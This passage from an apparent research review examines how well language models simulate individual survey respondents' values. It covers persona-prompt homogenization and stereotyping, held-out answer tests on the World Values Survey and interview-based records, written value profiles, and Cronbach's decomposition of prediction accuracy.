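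These results concern moods, symptoms and heart rate, and the evidence on values is more encouraging. *Does the Value Circle Exist Within Persons or Only Across Persons?* found that Schwartz's circle of compatible and conflicting values also appears in the profile of a single person, using five samples that included the general population in Britain and the United States and students in Iran. In *Between- and within-person structures of value traits and value states*, Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021) had adults complete a values questionnaire on three occasions, five to seven weeks apart, and also report for a week how important various values were in their everyday actions. The structures between and within people all fitted Schwartz's circle to some degree.

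A model could therefore use the general pattern of conflicts in population data and often be right about a person. But that pattern is not enough to determine which values the person puts first, or whether those priorities will last. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* analysed 34,129 sets of answers that 10,860 people gave over 11 years, after correcting for differences in how people use the scale. Differences between people accounted for 45% of the variance in hedonism and 59% in conformity, and the figures for five other values fell between these. The rest was variation in the same person's answers from one occasion to another, which included both real change and measurement error. This kind of analysis does not separate the two.

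A single-wave survey can therefore test whether a model can predict how one person's answers differ from another's at that time, but not how a person's answers would change after a religious conversion or losing a job.

### Ever finer groups

An obvious reply is to use smaller groups. "University-educated Catholic woman in her thirties from a small town in Ohio" is much more specific than "American." If a model matches the distribution of values in thousands of such groups, there may be little left to learn about their members.

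The reply is partly right, because dividing a group never lowers the between-group share of the variance and usually raises it, so finer labels can support better predictions. A shuffle within narrower groups can also change less, provided that their members resemble each other more.

However, dividing a survey sample into finer groups soon leaves too few people in each. A World Values Survey sample of 1,200 people, divided by sex, six age bands, three levels of education, and urban or rural residence, gives 72 cells with an average of 17 people each. If half the people in a population cell would say yes to a question, a sample of 17 has a standard error of 12 percentage points. Adding five income bands makes 360 cells with three or four people each, which raises the standard error to about 27 points and leaves hardly any distribution for a model to match. Adding four religious groups makes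 1,440 cells, more than there are respondents.

Small cells also make group membership look more informative than it is. Each cell's average partly reflects chance differences among the few people in it, and finer divisions pick up more of this noise. Even if the groups did not differ at all in the population, the 72 cells would appear to explain about 6% of the variance in a sample of 1,200, and the 360 cells about 30%. Researchers can avoid this by testing the cell averages on people who were not used to calculate them. They can also reduce the noise with regression models that pool information across similar cells. Neither method captures real differences between people in the same cell.

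Those differences seem to be large. Ahn and colleagues cite evidence that the variables in persona prompts explain less than 10% of the variance in human answers on many tasks. They also analysed a public data set of repeated survey answers, in which about 61% of the variance in people's deviations from the item means was stable. The two figures come from different data, so they can't be subtracted directly, but the gap is too wide for noise to explain most of the variance that the persona variables leave unexplained. In the Dutch results, too, the individual characteristics in the statistical model and each person's own trend over time together explained only a small part of the variance in values.

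More labels would help if researchers knew which ones to add, but they often do not, according to *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry*, a review of studies that follow one patient at a time. For example, the stress hormone cortisol is higher on average in people with mood disorders, but a study that followed 30 people individually found that the relation between cortisol and mood differed greatly from one person to the next. Splitting these people into subgroups would help only if researchers knew which characteristic separated them. With values, that characteristic may be something no survey records, such as a parent's illness or an admired teacher, and it may matter for one item and not for another.

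If the division continues until each group contains one person, the variance within groups disappears. Each human distribution is then a single answer, and matching it means predicting what that person said. This turns the group-level test into an individual-level test, for which the model needs information that distinguishes the person from everyone else who shares the same labels.

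## What a demographic label does to a model's answers

How much a persona prompt can achieve depends on how much its labels reveal about a person's answers. Hu and Collier (2024) measured this in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, using ten datasets of people's ratings of short texts for toxicity, politeness, irony and similar qualities. The raters' known characteristics, which sometimes included their attitudes, explained at most 10.6% of the variance in the ratings. In a survey about the 2012 US presidential election, such characteristics explained 72% of the variance in how people voted.

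Hu and Collier then put these characteristics into prompts for six models. On average the predictions improved only slightly, and GPT-4 became a little better at predicting irony ratings but a little worse at toxicity ratings. On survey questions, the prompts helped more where the characteristics were more informative. One model with 70 billion parameters explained 81% as much variance as a regression trained on the human answers. The small improvements therefore seemed to be due more to uninformative characteristics than to the models' inability to use them.

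Later results are less favourable to the models. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, simulated respondents from 30 countries on 42 items of the European Social Survey. When the prompt contained only age and gender, the simulated country averages had a median correlation of −.03 with the real ones. Adding the country's name raised it to .52, and further details brought no consistent gain. Within countries, the median correlation between simulated and real answers was at most .028. A regression on five demographic variables reached .21, so the labels contained some information about individuals that the models hardly used. Wang tested two small, older models. Part of the problem was also the answer format, since naming the ends of each scale in words raised the correlation within countries from .010 to .079 on a subset of 22 items.

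### Alignment and homogenization

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, examined what happens to individuals when a label makes a model's answers fit a population better. They took 1,000 respondents from the World Values Survey and 55 items, five from each of 11 topics, and had seven models answer in three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained nothing about the person. In the second, it contained a profile with the person's age, education, occupation, continent, socioeconomic status and immigration status. In the third, a conversation about career or investment advice replaced the profile. The analysis rests mainly on four measures:

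- Alignment is the correlation between a person's 55 answers and the model's 55 answers for that person, averaged over everyone.
- The homogenization rate is the share of people for whom the model's answers lie closer to the centre of the person's group than the person's own answers do. The centre is the group's median answer to each item, and the distance is the square root of the summed squared differences.
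- The variance ratio is the standard deviation of the model's answers within a group, divided by that of the human answers.
- Bias amplification is the distance between the model's centres for two groups, divided by the distance between the human centres. A value above 1 means that the model exaggerates the difference.

Zhong and colleagues formed groups by one attribute at a time and averaged the last three measures over the six attributes.

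| Model | Alignment, no profile | Alignment, profile | Homogenization, profile | Homogenization, dialogue | Variance ratio, profile | Bias amplification, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | .510 | .494 | 28.0% | 19.5% | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | .336 | .605 | 55.3% | 43.8% | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | .599 | .550 | 69.4% | 46.7% | 0.49 | 1.40 |
| QwQ-32B | .400 | .614 | 66.9% | 52.4% | 1.04 | 1.77 |
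| DeepSeek-V3 | .547 | .606 | 79.8% | 40.0% | 0.57 | 1.40 |
| GPT-5.1 | .584 | .613 | 80.8% | 32.4% | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | .558 | .617 | 83.2% | 71.7% | 0.57 | 1.46 |

Profiles raised alignment for five of the seven models and lowered it for the two smallest. However, most of the score depends little on the individual. GPT-5.1 scored .584 with no profile, using one set of answers for all 1,000 people, and the profile added only .029.

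For comparison, Zhong and colleagues calculated how often another member of a person's group was closer to the group's centre than that person was. This happened about 50% of the time, which they treated as the human baseline. Six models exceeded this baseline when given profiles. Zhong and colleagues concluded that profiles improve alignment by replacing individuals with group prototypes.

They also ran a permutation test to check whether the rates depended on the group labels. They shuffled the labels among respondents 10,000 times, recalculated the homogenization rate each time, and counted the real rate as significant if it was higher than 95% of the shuffled rates. The rate was significant for all six attributes in five models. This shows that these models' answers lie closer to the person's own group than to an arbitrary one, but accurate predictions would also produce a significant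 result.

Replacing the profile with a dialogue lowered the homogenization rate for every model, but the effect of additional turns differed between models. In conversations about careers, GPT-5.1's rate was 85% after one turn, 81% after three and 24% after five, while Qwen2.5-72B's was still 73% after five.

GPT-5 wrote the users' side of these conversations, so Zhong and colleagues also used 80 real ones from PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots. For three of the four models they tested, the answers were 11% to 16% further from the group centres when the model was given the conversation than when it was given the profile. For the fourth, Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was small and could have been chance.

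In a final experiment, Zhong and colleagues added statements about the person's values, such as that the person strongly valued family, to GPT-5.1's profile prompt. The statements came from the person's own survey answers, yet the homogenization rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. The researchers suggest that the statements reinforced the demographic signal, because values correlate with group membership. They call the result preliminary because they tested only one model and never tried the statements without the profile.

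### What the homogenization rate measures

A high rate would show that a model erased individuality only if accurate predictions of individuals had low rates. The table shows the approximate rates that various kinds of prediction would have on 55 items.

| Prediction for each person | Homogenization rate |
|---|---|
| The person's exact answers | 0% |
| The exact answers plus large random errors | near 0% |
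| One set of answers for everyone, far from what most people say | near 0% |
| The answers of a random member of the same group | about 50% |
| The best possible guess, if 61% of the variance is predictable | above 90% |
| The group's median answers | 100% |

The rate counts only predictions that lie closer to the centre than the person does, so a perfect prediction, which lies at the same distance, scores 0%. Random errors also lower the rate, because errors on many items almost always move a prediction farther from the centre.

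The fifth row matters most, because no real predictor is perfect. Suppose 61% of the variance in people's deviations from their group's centre is predictable, the stable share in the data Ahn and colleagues analysed. The best possible guess contains only the predictable part of each deviation, so it lies closer to the centre than the person's actual answers unless the unpredictable part happens to pull those answers back towards the centre. If the 55 items were independent, this would happen for fewer than 1% of people, and the best guess would have a homogenization rate above 99%. Real items are correlated, but even if they contained only as much separate information as 15 independent items, the rate would be about 91%.

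The human baseline is therefore a poor target. A model would reach a homogenization rate of 50% by giving each person the answers of someone else in the group, as Model B did in the first section. Predicting the group's average answers instead would halve the mean squared error but raise the homogenization rate to almost 100%.

A low rate isn't reassuring either. Llama-3.1-8B scored 28%, but its answers varied only 58% as much within groups as people's did. This suggests that it gave everyone similar answers, some way from what people in the group typically say. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that the model's answers were, on average, closer to the centre than the human answers, which is possible only if the 28% of people included some very distant outliers.

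The same problem affects the dialogue result. In both kinds of conversation, four of the seven models, including GPT-5.1, had lower alignment than when they were given no information about the person. The variance ratio also fell for six of the seven, so the simulated respondents in a group became more alike. The answers moved away from the group's centre without moving towards the people they were supposed to represent. This is unsurprising because GPT-5 wrote the users' messages from their demographic profiles and had to invent anything more personal.

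The PRISM conversations came from real people, but that check measured only the distance from group centres, not from the participants' own answers, so it can't show that the models represented the participants better. The value-statement results are ambiguous for a similar reason. GPT-5.1's rate could have risen because the statements reinforced a stereotype, or because they corrected errors that had pushed its answers away from the centre.

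### Shrinkage and stereotyping

Best guesses vary less than people's answers because they contain only the variance that the known characteristics explain. This is called shrinkage. But the average guess for each group defined by these characteristics still equals the group's true average. Shrinkage therefore makes the members of a group look more alike, but it can't push the groups' averages further apart.

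Stereotyping, in the sense of exaggerating differences between groups, widens the gap between their average answers. For example, two equally large groups might have average answers of 5 and 6 on a ten-point item, with a standard deviation of 2 within each group. The best guess from the label alone is 5 for everyone in the first group and 6 for everyone in the second. A stereotyped guess might be 4 and 7. Both guesses remove all variation within the groups, but the stereotyped one also widens the gap between them from 1 point to 3.

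*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of shrinkage. Six recent models predicted the life satisfaction of 93,901 World Values Survey respondents from profiles with more than 40 facts and answers. Life satisfaction is not a value, but the statistical problem is the same. Within income groups, the predictions varied 24% to 60% less than people's answers. Two ordinary regression methods trained on the survey also compressed the spread, so the effect is not unique to language models. The predicted differences between income groups were much closer to the actual ones. Each step up a ten-step income scale was associated with an increase of 0.22 points in people's life satisfaction and 0.24 to 0.28 points in the predictions.

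In Zhong and colleagues' results, too, shrinkage and stereotyping do not always occur together. GPT-5.1 had one of the highest homogenization rates, but its bias amplification was 0.95, so it did not exaggerate the differences between groups. QwQ-32B had a lower homogenization rate and as much variation within groups as people have, yet it exaggerated the differences between groups by 77%.

Even a variance ratio below 1 may be too high for a best guess about each person. At a ratio of 0.5, the model's answers have a quarter of the human variance, which is appropriate for a predictor that explains a quarter of the variance within a group. A few labels usually explain less. In Wang's study, the models' answers had about 60% of the human standard deviation, which is too little for a realistic population. It is also far too much for best guesses about individuals, because the models' answers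 were almost unrelated to individuals' answers. When Wang reran the same prompts, 95% of the model's variance within countries was random variation between runs.

Chen and colleagues report much stronger stereotyping. Their stereotyping index is the share of variance in the model's answers that lies between groups, minus the same share for people's answers. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variance in Americans' confidence in banks, but they explained up to 67% of the variance in the models' answers. However, shrinkage also raises this index. In the example above, 6% of the real variance lies between the two groups, and the share rises to 100% for both the best guess and the stereotyped one.

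Chen and colleagues also compared the gaps between groups directly, which is better evidence. They calculated the share of each group that chose the upper end of the scale, then subtracted the lowest share from the highest. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave single answers, the median gap was 2.3 times the human one on items from the US General Social Survey and 2.5 times on items from the World Values Survey. When asked whether government or individuals should be responsible for people's welfare, real groups with different levels of education differed by less than 5 percentage points, while the simulated groups differed by 74.

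Two features of the method probably inflate these figures. First, each simulated respondent gave one answer. If 55% of one group and 45% of another agree with a statement, a model that always gives the most likely answer will have everyone in the first group agree and everyone in the second disagree. The gap grows from 10 to 100 points even though the model's probabilities match the real percentages. The bias amplification scores of Zhong and colleagues also come from single answers. Second, Chen and colleagues calculated the human gaps from the full surveys but the simulated gaps from about 100 respondents per question. When several groups are that small, the difference between the highest and lowest is partly chance.

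Even so, models probably exaggerate some group differences. The 74-point gap is too large for chance alone, and Pew's simulated Republicans were almost unanimous on Israel when real ones were not. How much models exaggerate seems to depend on the topic and the answer format. Powdthavee found little exaggeration for income and life satisfaction. Xie, Liang and colleagues looked at a wider range of datasets in *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data*. According to Powdthavee's summary, they found answers that varied too little and were too strongly associated with one another, a combination they call typological reasoning.

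### Flattened identity groups

Shrinkage is a weak justification when a model is supposed to show the variety within a group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, asked four models to speak as an American with one of 16 identities, such as a Black woman, a member of Generation Z or a person with impaired vision. They collected 100 free-text answers per identity and question and compared them with answers from 3,200 human participants. Because the prompt described no particular individual, the 100 answers should have varied as much as answers from 100 members of the group.

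The models' answers varied less than people's for almost every model, identity and measure of diversity. When Wang and colleagues sorted the answers into five categories, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically fell into only three. Asked to speak as non-binary people, the models often described the same difficulty, that others ignored their pronouns, while the human participants disagreed about what being non-binary involves and used different pronouns. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, didn't solve the problem, because on most measures GPT-4's text became incoherent before its answers were as diverse as people's.

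Wang and colleagues attribute the flattening to training that rewards a model for predicting likely text, but this explanation is incomplete. The usual training objective, cross-entropy, is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real ones. If 60% of a group hold one view and 40% another, a model does worse by putting all the probability on the majority view. Later training to make models helpful and inoffensive may matter more, and Wang and colleagues suggest it as one reason the GPT models' answers were especially flat. But they also found flattening in a model trained without moralising answers, so this can't be the whole explanation.

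The models also misportrayed some groups. Wang and colleagues asked people outside each group to imitate its members, then compared the models' answers with these imitations and with the members' own answers. In most comparisons for non-binary people and people with impaired vision, the models' answers were closer to the imitations. For example, when GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned that it could not fully see the crowds at the border. Here the label changed the subject of the answer, which shrinkage or a lack of variety would not do. The four models date from 2023, and current ones may make these mistakes more or less often.

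### When the prompt contains more than labels

A model may still rely mainly on demographic labels when it is also given information about the individual. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built simulated respondents from people's answers to more than 500 questions and tested them on 164 new outcomes, such as willingness to share an article. The simulated answers varied less than the human answers on 154 of the outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulated answers differed on average by 0.25 from the real people's answers, but by 0.13 from the answers of simulated respondents built from demographic labels alone.

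Peng and colleagues interpret this as stereotyping, but the comparison has the same weakness as the homogenization rate. People's answers include random variation that no model can predict, so even a very good prediction may be closer to a cruder prediction than to the person's answer. The extra information did help a little to tell people apart, raising the average correlation with their answers from .145 to .197.

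A simulation that matches the person more often than it matches the model's default answers is more informative, because shrinkage works against that result. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) reports that simulations based on people's detailed accounts of themselves matched their answers 70% to 73% of the time, and matched the model's default answers less often. Simulations based on short personas agreed with a purely demographic prediction 75% of the time, more often than they agreed with the person.

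## Predicting a person's answers to questions the model has not seen

A held-out answer test measures how well a model predicts an individual's survey answers that it has not been shown. Researchers divide the questions in a long survey into a known set and a hidden set. They give the model a person's answers to the known questions, sometimes with demographic labels or an interview, and have it predict that person's answers to the hidden ones. They then score each prediction against the person's actual answer.

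The test is easier when the hidden questions closely resemble the ones whose answers the model is given. Someone who trusts the courts probably trusts the police too, so a model given the first answer can often predict the second without representing the person's values more broadly. If the record contains the hidden answer in other words, the model only has to copy it.

The percentage of correct predictions also needs a benchmark. One option is to predict the most common answer to each item, which requires no information about the person. Another is a method trained on other people's answers to the hidden items, which gives an idea of how well the person's known answers can predict the hidden ones. Some studies also report how often people give the same answer when asked again. This is a useful reference point, but a model's accuracy can exceed it. Someone who says yes on a random 80% of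 occasions gives the same answer twice only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a model that always predicts yes is right 80% of the time.

### The World Values Survey as a test of individuals

Jiang and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind on values. Their dataset covers 93,279 respondents to the World Values Survey, who answered 242 of the 253 items on average. The researchers set aside 800 people, balanced across demographic groups, and divided the items in three different ways. Each split hid 39 items from 13 topics. The models received 50 to 200 of a person's other answers, written as statements. For each hidden item, they had to choose the statement that best fitted the person. A model's score for each person was its average accuracy over the three splits, based on up to 117 predictions.

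The answer options came in two forms. The refined form keeps every option separate, while the polar form merges options on the same side of the scale, such as feeling very secure and feeling quite secure. The accuracies of 55% to 65% that the paper emphasises are for the polar form.

| Prediction method | Polar form | Refined form |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o, no information about the person | 54.8% | 33.1% |
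| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, 50 statements | 60.6% | |
| GPT-4o, 200 statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| Most common answer worldwide | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| Vote among the most similar respondents | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training, 200 statements | 74.7% | 60.6% |

In the polar form, 200 statements raised GPT-4o's accuracy by almost 9 points, but it was still less accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. The best untrained model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also fell below this baseline, at 64.7%. The comparison slightly favors the baseline because its answers came from the survey data, while the models were not given the most common answers.

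The vote among similar respondents shows how much information GPT-4o missed. It takes the majority answer among the people who share the most known answers with the person. The vote was 10 points more accurate than GPT-4o when it could search the whole survey, and it still reached 70.4% accuracy when it could search only 1,600 people. Jiang and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on up to 1,600 examples per item from people outside the test group, and it slightly outperformed the vote. Training also seems to help in smaller studies. *Beyond the Mean* reports that training on a small pilot sample beat other methods on nearly all measures for a survey about COVID-19 misinformation.

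Without training, the results don't clearly show whether statements or demographic labels are more useful. In the polar form, 50 statements helped GPT-4o about as much as the labels, but in the refined form even 200 statements helped less. Training gives a clearer comparison because it teaches the model how each kind of information relates to the answers. In the polar form, Llama-3.1-8B reached 67.4% when trained and tested with demographic labels and 73.5% when trained and tested with statements. These scores are about 2.5 and 8.5 points higher than predicting the most common answer.

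The results also differed widely between topics. GPT-4o's accuracy on religious values rose from 37.2% with no information to 72.8% with 200 statements, and on social trust it rose from 53.9% to 71.8%. With 200 statements, the model scored highest on happiness and well-being, at 78.6%, but it had scored 79.7% on that topic with no information. The statements didn't help with economic values either, where accuracy stayed at about 58%. The improvement on religious values is therefore much better evidence that the model used the person's answers than the higher score on happiness is.

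### Unequal accuracy across groups

A model may predict some people's answers better than others'. To measure this, Jiang and colleagues group the 800 people by one characteristic at a time, such as income, and calculate the model's accuracy for each group. They take the standard deviation of these accuracies, then average the standard deviations over 13 characteristics to get the Value Inequity Index. A lower index means more equal accuracy. If a model correctly predicted 60% of answers from people with low incomes, 63% from those with middle incomes and 66% from those with high incomes, income would contribute a standard deviation of about 2.4 points to the average.

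Llama-3.1-70B and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o both had an accuracy of 63.7%, but their inequity scores were 1.94 and 2.87, respectively. Training lowered the inequity score of Llama-3.1-8B from 2.97 to 2.22. The model's accuracy improved by 18 points for people in South America, where it had been lowest, and by less than 13 points for people in Oceania.

A low score is only desirable if the model is accurate, because random guessing would be about equally inaccurate for every group and would also score close to zero. A high score can also reflect differences between the groups themselves. The Oceania sample, for example, came entirely from New Zealand and gave unusually uniform answers, which makes its members easier to predict. One way to correct for this would be to subtract the accuracy of always guessing each group's most common answer from the model's accuracy for that group before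 comparing groups.

### Interviews and survey answers from the same people

Joon Sung Park, Carolyn Zou and colleagues compared several kinds of personal record for the same 1,052 US adults. They first published the study in 2024, using GPT-4o. The latest version, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

An AI interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours about their life story and views on society, asking follow-up questions based on their answers. The transcripts average about 6,500 words. Participants also wrote a short paragraph about themselves, answered the US General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

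To keep the hidden answers out of the records, the researchers removed the items they were about to predict from each person's survey answers. They also screened 54,694 pairs of interview questions and survey items for overlap, first with a language model and then by hand, and dropped 27 items. The table shows the results on the remaining 150 items.

| Prediction method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 35% |
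| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Opus 5.5, short self-description | 59.7% |
| Opus 5.5, demographics | 60.4% |
| Opus 5.5, other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Opus 5.5, interview | 69.4% |
| Opus 5.5, interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B after training, demographics | 62.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B after training, interview and survey answers | 75.2% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

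With the full record, Opus 5.5 was 13.5 points more accurate than guessing the most common answer and about as accurate as a statistical method trained on other participants' answers (72.6%). On the World Values Survey, the untrained models of 2024 were less accurate than guessing the most common answer. The two studies used different questions and populations, so newer models may not be the only reason for the better result.

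Demographic labels hardly helped. Training raised accuracy with the labels to only 62.2%, which suggests that the labels contain little information about these answers. Chen and colleagues gave four models only demographic information and found a similar limit. On ten items from the General Social Survey, the best model tied with a demographic lookup table at 58.9%, and a regression reached 62.2%. On their 16 World Values Survey items, all four models were 11 to 22 points less accurate than the table.

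The interviews and survey answers were equally useful on average, but the interviews led to better predictions about work, religion, class and well-being, and the survey answers to better predictions of attitudes. Much of each interview was also unnecessary, since accuracy was still 67.1% after the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript.

Some of these predictions required no understanding of anyone's values. Park and colleagues found that participants directly stated the answer to about one scored item in ten during their interviews, and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Some items ask about people's circumstances. If a participant mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work. The overall accuracy therefore reflects knowledge of people's circumstances as well as their values.

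The records improved predictions of what people would say about themselves and society, but not of how they would behave in economic games, where money was at stake and participants decided, for instance, how much to share with someone else. Predictions from demographics or a short self-description correlated at about .56 with participants' choices, compared with .45 to .50 for predictions from interviews, survey answers or both. People's own choices were more consistent than this, with a correlation of .90 between the two occasions.

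Park and colleagues also compared accuracy across groups. When the model had only demographics, its accuracy differed by 7.9 points between the political groups it predicted best and worst. With interviews and survey answers, the gap shrank to 5.2 points. Participants' consistency over two weeks also differed by 5.2 points, so some of the remaining gap may reflect differences in how stable people's answers are.

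The study's best-known figure comes from its 2024 version, which reported a relative accuracy of 85%, according to Peng and colleagues. Relative accuracy is the model's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. In the new figures, a model given both the interview and survey answers reaches 92%, but always guessing the most common answer would score 75%. Outsiders can't check the screening against the interviews, which remain private. Three of the study's authors later founded a company that develops simulations of people, though they had designed the study and collected the data before then.

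### When the hidden questions are about something new

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, released a public alternative called Twin-2K-500. It contains the answers of 2,058 people in the United States to more than 500 questions. They spent an average of 145 minutes answering them over four survey waves. The questions cover personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and well-known experiments on judgement.

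In the first test on these data, each simulated respondent received a person's record as text. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), which reuses the simulations, reports that the record left out the answer to the task being tested. Peng and colleagues report an average accuracy of 72%, while people matched their own earlier answers with an accuracy of 81.7%, according to the preprint of the dataset paper, *Twin-2K-500* (2025). But the test did not compare the full record with demographics alone, so it couldn't show whether the hundreds of other answers improved accuracy.

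To make that comparison, Peng and colleagues invited the same participants to 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring algorithms. To calculate accuracy, the researchers divided the average distance between prediction and answer by the length of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model predicts 6, the accuracy is 0.833. They also calculated the correlation between predictions and answers across people for each outcome, then averaged the correlations.

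| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | .197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | .145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | .080 |
| (Random choice, no model) | 0.629 | .001 |

The difference in accuracy between the full record and demographics was small enough to be chance. The correlation improved more clearly but remained weak, and part of it may not come from information about the person. Even when GPT-4.1 was given no information about the participants, the correlation was .080, because some participants saw different versions of a question and its answers varied with theirs.

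Peng and colleagues tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the dataset, but none did much better. The highest average correlation, .232, came from the original GPT-4.1 with the randomness of its answers set to zero. Correlations were lower for political outcomes and for questions where one answer would make a person look good, both of which are common in surveys of values.

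A detailed record helped a lot in one study and little in the other. The two scores are not comparable, but scoring alone probably doesn't explain the difference. For survey items with ordered options, Park and colleagues also report a correlation, which estimates how closely the opinions behind the simulated and real answers agree. It was .64 with interviews and survey answers, compared with .76 for the participants' own retest. The difference between the studies more likely comes from how closely the known questions were related to the hidden ones. Park's participants had discussed their lives and society at length and had answered many other items from the same social survey. In Twin-2K-500, more than half of the questions measure personality, which may reveal little about someone's view of hiring algorithms. Answers to such new and specific questions may also be less stable, leaving less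 for any model to predict.

In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on a telephone survey of 1,206 people in Taiwan after the 2024 elections. They gave the models five demographic facts and 28 answers per person and had them predict 14 hidden answers. By design, the 28 answers included at least one on a topic related to each hidden answer. For example, a model could use a person's trust in other institutions to predict how much that person trusted political parties. The prompt also stated how the population had answered each hidden item.

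The best language model, Qwen3.5-27B, was right 52.1% of the time. Always predicting the most common answer was right 46.6% of the time, and a regression on demographics 47.0%. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 58.3% when trained on the same kinds of information. The language models had information on how common each answer was, so the most common answer is a fair benchmark for them. Qwen beat it by 5.5 points, less than half of the random forest's 11.7-point gain.

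Questions linked to party loyalty were among the easiest. The models averaged 67.2% accuracy on which party would do most for welfare, about the same as the random forest. They were least accurate on where people placed themselves between independence for Taiwan and unification with China, with 23.3% against the random forest's 56.1%. Ku and colleagues suggest that the 11-point scale combines several issues and that safety training may have made the models cautious. The difficulty of the scale can't be the whole explanation, since the random forest was much more accurate on the same question. The random forest's high accuracy suggests that many people chose the same point, while two of the three models spread their answers more widely than people did.

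### Which information to include

CNews' *Ученые СПбГУ выяснили, какие психологические особенности человека способен воспроизводить ИИ* (September 2026) describes a study published in IEEE Access. Researchers at St Petersburg State University and two partner institutes interviewed 645 people, then had five models predict their answers to psychological tests covering 38 measures, including personality traits, values and moral attitudes. For some measures, the models predicted answers better from a shorter, more relevant extract of the interview than from a longer one.

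The models did best on characteristics that people reveal fairly directly when they talk about themselves, such as religiosity and extraversion. They did worse on hedonistic attitudes, hidden anxiety and beliefs about justice. They also idealised people, overestimating their kindness and honesty and underestimating their materialism. CNews describes these errors as systematic. If they affect everyone to a similar degree, researchers could correct them by shifting the scores, but this would not help a model distinguish one person's materialism from another's.

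*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026), a study of attitudes to retirement and money in France, Germany and Spain, also found that information about the topic helped. The researchers simulated the same people from either seven demographic facts or about 175 of their survey answers. Predictions from demographics clustered around the average and, on questions of financial knowledge, included too few wrong answers and "don't know" responses. Using the survey answers reduced these problems but did not eliminate them.

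A model can also predict a person's answers from a summary of their record. Park and colleagues had a language model condense the interviews into bullet points, and accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. Peng and colleagues found that a summary about a tenth as long as the full record performed very similarly. In *From Five Dimensions to Many* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), models used the personality questionnaires of 816 people to predict their answers on nine other psychological scales, and the predictions improved when the models received a written summary as well as the original scores.

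### Written value profiles

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) used one model to turn some of a person's ratings or opinions into a value profile, a short description of the values that could explain them. A second model uses only the profile to predict the person's other answers. The researchers trained this second model on half of the participants and tested it on the other half. They used the same procedure with demographics and with the original answers in place of the profile.

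They measured how much each kind of information reduced the model's loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's real answer. Suppose a model gives every real answer a probability of 0.50 with no information about the person, 0.60 with their earlier answers, and 0.57 with the profile. With base-2 logarithms, the loss falls from 1 to 0.737 with the earlier answers and to 0.811 with the profile. The profile therefore keeps 0.189/0.263, or 72%, of the usable information. Unlike accuracy, this measure also counts increases in the probability of a correct answer that the model would have chosen anyway.

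On the four large datasets, which covered US opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgements, the profiles that Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote kept more than 70% of the usable information in the earlier answers. Demographics usually added little, except on OpinionQA, where they were more informative than the profiles because they included political affiliation. Combining the profile with demographics generally worked better than either alone. A practical advantage of a profile over a list of answers is that the person can read it and object to it.

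Sorensen and colleagues then tested whether each person needed their own profile. They selected a few profiles from a pool of 100 and assigned each person the one that best predicted some of their known answers. On OpinionQA and the toxicity dataset, eight shared profiles did roughly as well as individual profiles, and two kept more than half of the usable information. The individual profiles on these datasets therefore mostly captured types of people, although these types were more useful than demographic groups. Shared profiles worked less well for hate speech and moral judgements. Either people differ in more ways on these subjects, or the method failed to find the right types.

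## Separating what is particular to a person from what everyone shares

Someone who predicts another person's questionnaire answers can be right for reasons that have nothing to do with that person. Psychologists worked this out in the 1950s, when a common way to measure how well people understood others was to have them fill in a questionnaire as another person would and then add up their errors. Lee Cronbach (1955), in *Processes Affecting Scores on "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, showed that the total mixes several abilities. If a judge predicts several people's answers to the same items, the squared errors divide exactly into four parts:

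- elevation: whether the judge's predictions are too high or too low overall
- differential elevation: whether the judge can tell who gives higher answers in general
- stereotype accuracy: whether the judge can tell which items get higher answers in general
- differential accuracy: whether the judge can tell who gives an unusually high or low answer to which item

A judge with a good sense of how people usually answer can have a lower total error than one who knows the individuals well but misjudges the typical answer.

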